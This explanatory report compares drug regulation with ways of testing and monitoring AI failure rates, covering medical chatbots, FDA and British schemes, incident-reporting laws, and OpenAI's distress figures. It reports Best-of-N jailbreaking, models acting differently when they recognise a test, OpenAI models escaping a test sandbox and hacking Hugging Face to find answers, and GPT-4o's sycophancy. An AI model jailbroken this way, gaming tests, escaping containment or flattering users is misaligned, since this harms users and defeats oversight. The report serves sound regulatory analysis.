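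Drug trials have this problem too when they leave out older and sicker patients. For AI, the gap between test and use may be wider, since people can type anything. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has run a programme in which developers test medical AI under its supervision. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concluded that controlled testing alone doesn't sufficiently represent real-world performance.

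Failures also cluster by scenario. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 conversations but not 30,000 independent trials, because a model that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail on most of its rewordings. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the 30,000 conversations count as about 594 independent trials, which support a failure rate of about 1 in 200.

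Some users search for failures on purpose. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that keeps changing a harmful request at random, for example by scrambling letters or switching capitals, until the model complies. With up to 10,000 variations per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker needs only one variation that works and can then publish it, so a failure that affects one random prompt in a million can become common within a day.

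A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, but a developer may replace an AI model several times a year. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again with no clean trials. If the maker of a medical app rents its model from another company, it may not control these changes. Rerunning the old tests takes little work and will catch many problems, but the more often developers reuse the same cases, the less they learn about how the model will handle new ones. There is also evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

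### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet happened in testing.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first estimated each prompt's chance of producing a particular bad answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by generating many answers to the same prompt. Then they looked at the riskiest prompts. The highest chance tends to follow a regular curve as the number of prompts grows, and the researchers extended this curve to more prompts than they had tested. If *q* is the chance for the riskiest prompt, −ln(−ln *q*) rises by about the same amount each time the number of prompts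 grows tenfold.

This example uses invented measurements for the first two rows:

| Prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A tester who read only the answers to the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, if 100 people each used the riskiest of a million prompts, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one got the bad answer.

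Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that would gain the model power. The method worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they used to make the forecast. Most of their forecasts for dangerous chemistry were within a factor of ten of the true risk, which is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one but not to check a limit of 5.4%.

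Later work applied a similar idea to attackers who keep trying. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts to predict how many attacks would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

Both methods depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones. They can stand in for a much larger test of the same kind, but they can't predict what happens when people find a new use for the product or attackers invent a new technique. Developers also have to know which bad answer to look for.

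### Accuracy and patients' health

Even a very large test of a product's answers does not show whether the product improves anyone's health. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence on all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time | 34 | 2.5% |
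| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes for patients, such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. The search could have missed studies that didn't name the device clearly, and software that only sharpens an image doesn't need a trial that counts deaths. But many of these devices are supposed to help doctors find or treat disease, and almost none has public evidence that patients do better. Lunde blames the cost and difficulty of large trials, weak financial incentives and the rule that lets a company show only that its device resembles an older one. Other countries often rely on FDA clearance, so a device with little evidence can spread to hospitals unlike those where its maker tested it.

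In the trial at Penda's clinics, the AI tool reduced errors. Fewer patients reported not feeling better with the tool (3.8%) than without it (4.3%), but that difference could have been due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group. They would need far fewer to show that the tool reduces errors, so companies have a reason to measure errors instead.

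### The tests the FDA is considering

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes testing generative AI devices somewhat like the way medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Examiners can't test a new doctor on every case that might come up in a career, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. The FDA would similarly combine "non-clinical device benchmarking" with "clinical confirmation".

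Benchmarking means running many test cases without real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, and the assessor would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The chest-pain chatbot examples in this table are illustrative.

| Group | Element | Possible test of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Symptoms that become alarming halfway through |
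| Safety | Staying within its permitted scope | A parent who describes a child's symptoms as their own |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | A case on which cardiologists disagree |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Advice that changed in a recent guideline |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | A user who doesn't mention arm pain until asked |
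| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | A heart rate of 700, which must be a typing error |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A frightened user who reads poorly |
| Generalisability | Robustness | The same symptoms in a different order |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Users with diabetes, or who write in dialect |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools safely | A request to cancel a hospital appointment |

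The two elements on generalisability address some of the weaknesses of cheap tests. Testing reworded versions of the same case shows how much failures cluster, and reporting results separately for subgroups can reveal differences that an average hides. The device company would have to set its methods and pass marks in advance, and test the finished product instead of the underlying model. Graders, including any language model used as one, should be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

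The FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products directly. Public benchmarks have known problems. A model may have seen the questions in training, the questions may have become too easy, or they may not resemble real patient cases. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but it would need a steady supply of new ones.

Clinical confirmation comes in five forms, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

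1. **Retrospective evaluation:** testers run the product on records of real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the product runs alongside normal care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients with set symptoms.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** doctors judge the product's output in real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** researchers follow patients while the product is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

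Shadow deployment would suit the chest-pain chatbot. If the city's nurse line takes 2,000 calls about chest pain a week and 10% are emergencies, the company could collect the 750 emergencies it needs in about four weeks without putting anyone at risk. Doctors would later check medical records to see who had needed an ambulance. But only a prospective study can show whether frightened people at home follow the chatbot's advice, or what they would have done without it.

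According to Innolitics, the FDA wouldn't require a prospective study for every device. For questions with no single correct answer, the agency might compare the product with a clinician panel's consensus or with a "median clinician in practice". The median clinician is closer to the care most patients would otherwise get.

The FDA hasn't decided how many cases these tests should include and, according to Innolitics, is asking how to set sample sizes for clinical confirmation. The rule of three would give a minimum for each element. If the tolerable rate of dangerous advice is 1 in 1,000, a company needs at least 3,000 independent cases with no dangerous advice, so 200 polished cases would be too few.

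### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

In the paper, the FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely after release, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Covington reads this as a sign that the agency may be open to moving some checks to after release. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers for the approaches in the paper.

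Innolitics strongly favours exchanging some testing before release for monitoring afterwards, and has asked the FDA for this since 2024. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of the product in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product and its users change. It adds that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. These are good points, but the consultancy sells its services to the companies that would save money. Patients would also take on some of the risk that the company now pays to reduce.

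A regulator could limit that risk by releasing a product in stages. Suppose a company has 3,000 clean test conversations, and the regulator will accept at most five expected serious failures per stage, even at the highest plausible rate. If each stage goes well, the next one can be larger:

| Stage | Clean conversations so far | Highest plausible failure rate | Conversations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
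| First | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | 8,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 13,300 |
| Third | 21,300 | 1 in 7,100 | 35,600 |
| After the third | 56,900 | 1 in 19,000 | For the regulator to decide |

The company starts with a tenth of the tests needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and passes the full number during the third stage. But the method depends on someone noticing the failures. If the company notices only one in ten, 56,900 apparently clean conversations support a rate of only about 1 in 1,900, and each stage may have harmed ten times as many people as planned.

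The exchange therefore works best for products whose failures are obvious and whose makers can withdraw them quickly. Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the European Union and the United States moved more of their oversight of medical AI into real-world use in 2026, and warns that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

### TEMPO and Britain's "L-plates"

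Two official schemes would let patients use some products before the usual evidence is complete. One is TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025. It covers digital health devices, with or without AI, for patients in ACCESS, a payment programme within Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. ACCESS covers conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression.

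In September 2026, an independent commission set up by Britain's MHRA recommended staged authorisation, in which new models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers put on their cars. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but on staged authorisation it committed only to "exploring" new pathways. It plans to publish a timetable by spring 2027.

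| | TEMPO | British staged authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | The FDA agrees not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale | The MHRA would grant a limited authorisation first |
| Where patients would use the product | With health organisations in the ACCESS programme | With health providers that are ready to manage AI safely |
| Safeguards | Agreed for each device, such as cautions on the label and record-keeping | Close supervision and additional risk controls |
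| Evidence | Data from real use, which the company shares with the FDA | Data from real use, to support full authorisation |
| Status | Pilot announced in December 2025 | Government exploring it |

The details of TEMPO come from Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*, and the details about British providers come from HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

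TEMPO's main attraction is its link to ACCESS, which pays health organisations in full only if patients reach measurable targets, such as controlled blood pressure. ACCESS should therefore produce the kind of evidence that Lunde found for only three devices. TEMPO's main weakness is consent. Morgan Lewis reports that companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethical review of studies, so patients could take part in what is effectively an experiment without knowing it. Patients told the British commission that they want to know when AI is part of their care, and the commission recommended ways to inform them.

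The British announcements don't give a failure rate at which a product would move up a stage or lose its authorisation. The MHRA could write one into each authorisation, along with the number of patients needed to test it. Without such figures, a company could remain at the first stage for years while its sales grew.

### The warning from accelerated approval

The FDA has done something similar since 1992 through accelerated approval, which covers drugs for serious diseases that lack good treatments. A company can sell its drug after showing an effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug helps patients live longer or feel better.

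Many of these trials are late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (2022) found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

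Clinical benefit also often goes unconfirmed after accelerated approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate measure.

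The FDA gave Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but its results didn't appear until 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer objected. The agency made its final decision to withdraw it in April 2023, after the drug had been available for 12 years without proven benefit.

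A company with a product already on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Patients are also less willing to join a trial where they might not get a treatment that any doctor can prescribe. Accelerated approval has still brought some valuable drugs to patients years sooner, including early HIV treatments, so Congress kept it and tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can withdraw approval more quickly if the trial fails.

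For AI, accuracy on test questions is the obvious surrogate, and the confirmatory study would measure what happens to users. A slow study would be even less useful than for drugs, because the company might replace the model before the results arrived. A regulator could make a provisional authorisation expire on a fixed date unless the company produced the results, which would give the company a reason to finish early.

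The regulator could also use the release itself as the trial. If the chest-pain chatbot were going to 40 remote towns, the regulator could choose 20 at random to receive it six months before the others. Researchers could then compare how quickly people with heart attacks reached hospital in the two groups of towns, while the company was still waiting for permission to expand.

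## Surveillance after release

Releasing a product in stages protects people only if somebody notices the failures. Drug regulators look for them through post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms and benefits once people are using it. Much of this evidence consists of reports about individual patients, which can suggest a new harm but can't show how often it happens.

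### From one report to a decision

If a patient develops jaundice soon after starting a new migraine drug, the doctor can send the FDA a report describing the patient, the drug and the reaction. American doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the agency within 15 days.

Staff then code the report using standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. If one doctor writes "jaundice" and another writes "skin turned yellow", coders give both the same term. Analysts can then count the reports and look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm without proving a cause.

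If jaundice stands out, reviewers remove duplicate reports and check whether each patient's jaundice began after the first dose, cleared up when the patient stopped the drug and returned if the patient restarted it. They also look for other explanations, such as hepatitis. The FDA draws on other evidence too, including published studies, reports of medication errors and new data on similar drugs.

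The agency may then repeat its benefit-risk assessment, considering how doctors now use the drug and what alternatives exist, and decide whether to change the label, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio is a simple statistic for finding signals. It divides the share of a product's reports that mention a harm by the same share for all other products. If 30 of 1,000 reports on the migraine drug mention jaundice, the share is 3%. If 100 of 10,000 reports on other drugs mention it, the share is 1%, so the ratio is 3.

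Analysts commonly treat a harm as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic tests whether the difference could easily be chance. Here it is about 30, so reviewers should investigate.

Publicity can distort the ratio. If a news story prompts 1,000 more people to report headaches from the migraine drug, jaundice makes up only 30 of 2,000 reports and the ratio falls to 1.5. The signal disappears even though the drug is as dangerous as before.

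The ratio's denominator is reports rather than patients, so a ratio of 3 also doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk of jaundice. The 30 reports might represent 30 cases among 300,000 patients, a rate of 1 in 10,000. If doctors reported only one case in 20, the same 30 reports might represent 600 cases among 60,000 patients, a rate of 1 in 100.

### Sentinel and the missing denominator

To calculate a rate, the FDA needs to know how many people took a drug and what happened to them. In 2007, Congress told the agency to build a system for this, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems put their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they run it and return mainly summary counts.

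The records might contain 80 cases of jaundice per 100,000 patient-years for the migraine drug, compared with 60 for an older drug. The risk would then be about 1.3 times as high, not three times, with one extra case for every 5,000 patients treated for a year.

Records can also correct a false alarm. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The older drug warfarin also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had little reason to report it. In 2012, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. A later study of older Americans, which adjusted for more differences between patients, found somewhat more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran but much less in the brain.

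### Rofecoxib

The best-known failure of drug surveillance involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Its main advantage over older painkillers was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds.

By spring 2000, Merck had results from a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article presenting the trial to doctors that November included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib.

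The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label didn't include them until April 2002.

The answer came from a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred 1.5 times per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 times with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval. An FDA scientist and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though this depends on uncertain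 assumptions about dose and risk.

Reports from doctors were unlikely to reveal the problem. At the rates in the second trial, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would expect 0.75 of these events a year, compared with 0.39 if none of them took it. A doctor couldn't notice that difference, and a heart attack in an older patient doesn't look like a drug reaction.

But better detection would have solved only part of the problem. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the existing trials and concluded that the evidence of a higher risk of heart attacks was already strong by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their analysis. At the time, the FDA had no general power to order a safety study or a label change after approval. Congress gave it both powers in the 2007 law that led to Sentinel. A surveillance system therefore needs someone with the authority and a reason to act on a signal before the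 company is ready to.

### Incident-reporting laws for AI

The main AI laws cover the first step of surveillance, the report. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents, which DLA Piper (2025) summarises as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
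- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system. Under the draft, a malfunction may include misclassifications or a significant drop in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

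According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to track and report serious incidents and possible remedies.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which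 doesn't require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days |
| Urgent deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None in the article | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
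| Who receives the report | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State emergency office; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| Status in December 2026 | Largely waiting for the high-risk rules | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. In July 2026, the European Union postponed these and its other main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start will generally be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

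According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because device law has its own reporting rules. If the chest-pain chatbot told someone with a heart attack to stay at home and the person died, the company would report the death under device law. SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because bad medical advice doesn't fit any of its four categories.

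SB 53's reporting rules also didn't cover an incident much closer to the law's purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident under SB 53 because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe and began in a safety test.

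Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September, after this and other incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

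None of these duties produces a failure rate. A report under SB 53 must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not how many people used the model. The EU could fill this gap fairly easily, because its Commission must publish a template for companies' monitoring plans by September 2027 and could use it to ask for the number of uses alongside the number of failures.

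### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, though no law requires them to. Their projects include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme.

| Database | How incidents get in | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a published report, and editors group reports of the same event | Mostly contains events that reached the press |
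| OECD monitor | Software searches news from around the world | Can misclassify stories or count publicity as harm |
| AIAAIC Repository | Contributors add incidents and controversies | Mixes injuries with disputes about ethics |
| MITRE scheme | Organisations submit incidents confidentially, and members see anonymised versions | The public can't check it |

These databases are useful for the same purpose as doctors' reports. A hospital buying a transcription program can look up how similar programs have failed and test for those failures. But a famous chatbot will appear more often than an obscure one that fails just as often, so counting entries is a poor way to compare products. A proportional reporting ratio calculated from these entries would also be distorted, because journalists prefer new and strange failures to common ones.

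Developers also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it found few details of how the exchange works. The institute also found no framework at Meta for reporting serious incidents.

### What developers can do that drug makers can't

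A drug company rarely sees what happens after a patient takes its drug, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can take a random sample of conversations and count the failures. The developer then knows both the number of failures and the number of conversations they came from, and doesn't have to wait for users to complain. If the true failure rate is about 1%, a sample of roughly 9,500 conversations is enough to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points.

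The company can also replay a conversation. If a user reports that the chest-pain chatbot gave dangerous advice, the company can enter the same symptoms 100 times and count how often the chatbot repeats the advice, as long as it has kept the version the user spoke to. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a patient's heart attack can't repeat the heart attack to find out.

After release, an AI developer can change every copy on its servers within hours, while a drug company has to contact pharmacies and patients. But a bad update is also more dangerous, because it can reach every user at once. Developers can limit this risk by first giving an update to a random 1% of users and comparing them with everyone else, who serve as a control group. Drug makers lose their control group when a drug goes on general sale.

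Fixing a faulty system quickly can make the failure harder to investigate. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A developer should therefore save the faulty version before replacing it.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is an example of this kind of measurement. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the two groups. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

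These figures count people in distress, not ChatGPT's failures. The failure rate would be the share of those people who received a harmful or inadequate reply. OpenAI said that updates had reduced the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it didn't give the rate itself. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, 9% of the new model's replies were inadequate, compared with 23% of the previous model's. OpenAI warned that such tests don't represent ordinary use. If 1% of the 1.2 million users received an inadequate reply, that would be 12,000 people a week, and if 9% did, it would be 108,000.

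Small detection errors also matter when the condition is so rare. Suppose 0.10% of users are planning suicide. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else gives a measured rate of 0.15%. If engineers halve the false flags, the measured rate drops to 0.12%, although nobody is safer. OpenAI acknowledged that false positives were a problem and said that later figures might not be comparable with these. Even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

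It is hardest to tell whether ChatGPT causes any of this distress. In a 2023 government survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each period of planning lasted four weeks, about 0.11% of adults would be planning suicide at any given time. That is close to OpenAI's 0.15%, but the comparison is weak evidence because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of American adults, not everyone who is planning suicide mentions it to a chatbot, and the four-week figure is a guess.

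The missing background rate makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than they would be without ChatGPT, but it is less of an obstacle to comparing two versions. If OpenAI assigned versions at random, it would need about 1.1 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165%. That is a tiny fraction of its users but far more people than any drug trial could enrol. A rise would show that the new version affected what users said, and reviewers would then have to find out whether the version had made users more suicidal or just more willing to talk.

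### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. After the update, which reached all users by 25 April, the model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Users began posting examples online. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

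OpenAI said that its tests before release had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said that it should have listened to the testers and that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

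Withdrawing the ChatGPT update took days, compared with years for rofecoxib, partly because the fault was so obvious. Screenshots of its absurd praise spread quickly, but users would have had nothing similar to share if it had missed slightly more heart attacks. The withdrawal also did users little harm, because they went back to the version they had been using the week before, whereas a patient who stops natalizumab may relapse. Developers should therefore restore an old version on much weaker evidence than a regulator would need to withdraw a drug.

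### What rate should trigger action

Drug companies have withdrawn products on very different amounts of evidence. Biogen stopped selling natalizumab after two reports of PML, while rofecoxib stayed on sale for four years after a trial with 20 heart attacks. One reason is that heart attacks are common in older people, but PML is almost unknown in people with MS who don't take such drugs, so two cases were alarming.

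An AI product with a tolerable failure rate already has an obvious reference point, but an observed rate will move above and below the true one by chance. The chest-pain chatbot's limit in the city is 5.4%, and it missed 4% of emergencies in testing. About 830 adults a month consult it during an emergency. If doctors check hospital records for a random 400 of them, the company could agree to these triggers before release:

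| Missed emergencies in 400 | Response | Chance per month if the true rate is 4% | If it is 5.4% | If it is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | Doctors review every missed case and look for a cause | 3% | 33% | 95% |
| 30 or more | The company restores the previous version or sends users to the nurse line | 0.1% | 5% | 67% |

The trigger for an investigation is lower because an unnecessary investigation only takes up some doctors' time. But each monthly check is another chance for a false alarm, so a chatbot that kept missing 4% would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one in a year. Vaccine safety researchers, who may check their data every week, set stricter thresholds to allow for repeated checks.

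The second trigger may be set too high. If an update raised the miss rate from 4% to 8%, the chatbot would miss about 33 more emergencies a month, and there would be a one-in-three chance that the increase didn't set off the trigger in the first month. If the previous version is available and works well, the company could restore it at 24 misses while the doctors investigate. It should wait for stronger evidence if the only alternative is to leave people without help, as in the remote town.

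Some failures should trigger an investigation after a single case, even if the monthly failure rate is low. For example, if the chatbot advised someone to take a lethal dose of a drug, the company should investigate that conversation immediately.

### Privacy and control of the data

The monthly check on the chest-pain chatbot requires matching conversations to hospital records, and many users wouldn't want the company to see both. To reduce this problem, the company could borrow from Sentinel's design and send the hospital a coded list of users and the advice they received, and the hospital could return only the number of emergencies and misses. For failures that reviewers can recognise from the conversation alone, a few thousand conversations with names removed may be enough. Neither approach is perfectly private, since people reveal their identity in what they write. A search for very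 rare failures also has to cover many more conversations. Users should at least know that the company takes samples, and a regulator should limit how long the company keeps them.

The objection that developers control the evidence is harder to answer. A developer decides what counts as a failure, which conversations to sample and whether to publish the result. Merck similarly held the data on rofecoxib and favoured the explanation that protected its sales. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the day after OpenAI published its distress figures, the New York Times ran an article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research at the company. Adler argued that OpenAI should publish such figures regularly instead of asking people to take its word for its progress.

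Regular publication would help only if the definitions stayed the same. A developer that changes its detector should apply the old and new versions to the same conversations and publish both results, so that readers can tell a real improvement from a change in measurement.

Outsiders also need a way to check failure rates. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, recommends that California strengthen its capacity for independent assessment and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can inspect premises, appoint independent experts, order access to a system and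 require the company to keep data. It could use those powers to draw a random sample of conversations and have its own reviewers count the failures.

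## Errors that nobody notices

Reviewers who sample a chatbot's conversations can't count failures they don't recognise, and users can't protect themselves from errors they don't notice. Some people see this as a reason not to judge AI by the methods of drug regulation. They argue that a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, whereas a patient can see a side effect such as a rash.

### Three chances to notice

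The user may spot an AI error before acting on it, which prevents the harm. Someone may later trace a harm to the system, which is too late for that user but can lead to a report or a repair. A regulator may also see a pattern across many cases, even if nobody could have recognised the error in any one of them.

| Failure | Does anyone notice in time? | Can anyone trace the harm later? | Can a regulator see the pattern? |
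|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant writes code that won't run | Almost always | There is no harm to trace | Easily, from error logs |
| Natalizumab causes PML | Sometimes, if a check-up reveals it early | Usually, because PML is otherwise so rare | Yes, from a few reports |
| Rofecoxib causes a heart attack | No | No, because heart attacks are common anyway | Only by comparing large groups |
| The chest-pain chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home | Rarely | Often, if the family finds the conversation | Yes, by matching conversations to hospital records |
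| A hiring program rejects a good applicant | No | Hardly ever, because the employer never sees the applicant's work | Only by studying rejected applicants |

How often a system can be allowed to fail depends partly on how likely people are to notice its errors, because an error caught in time usually does little harm. Being able to trace errors and see patterns in them mainly affects how long a fault lasts before someone fixes it.

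### Severity, occurrence and detectability

Engineers have included detectability in their risk scores for decades. In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each one for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability. In a common version, each score runs from 1 to 10, and a detectability score of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores and gives higher priority to failures with higher results.

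A hospital might score three failures of an AI assistant like this (the scores are invented):

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a doctor's name | 1 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Recommends 100 times the normal dose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |

The overdose is the most severe failure, but a pharmacist would almost certainly stop it. The missing allergy gets priority because the summary looks complete without it.

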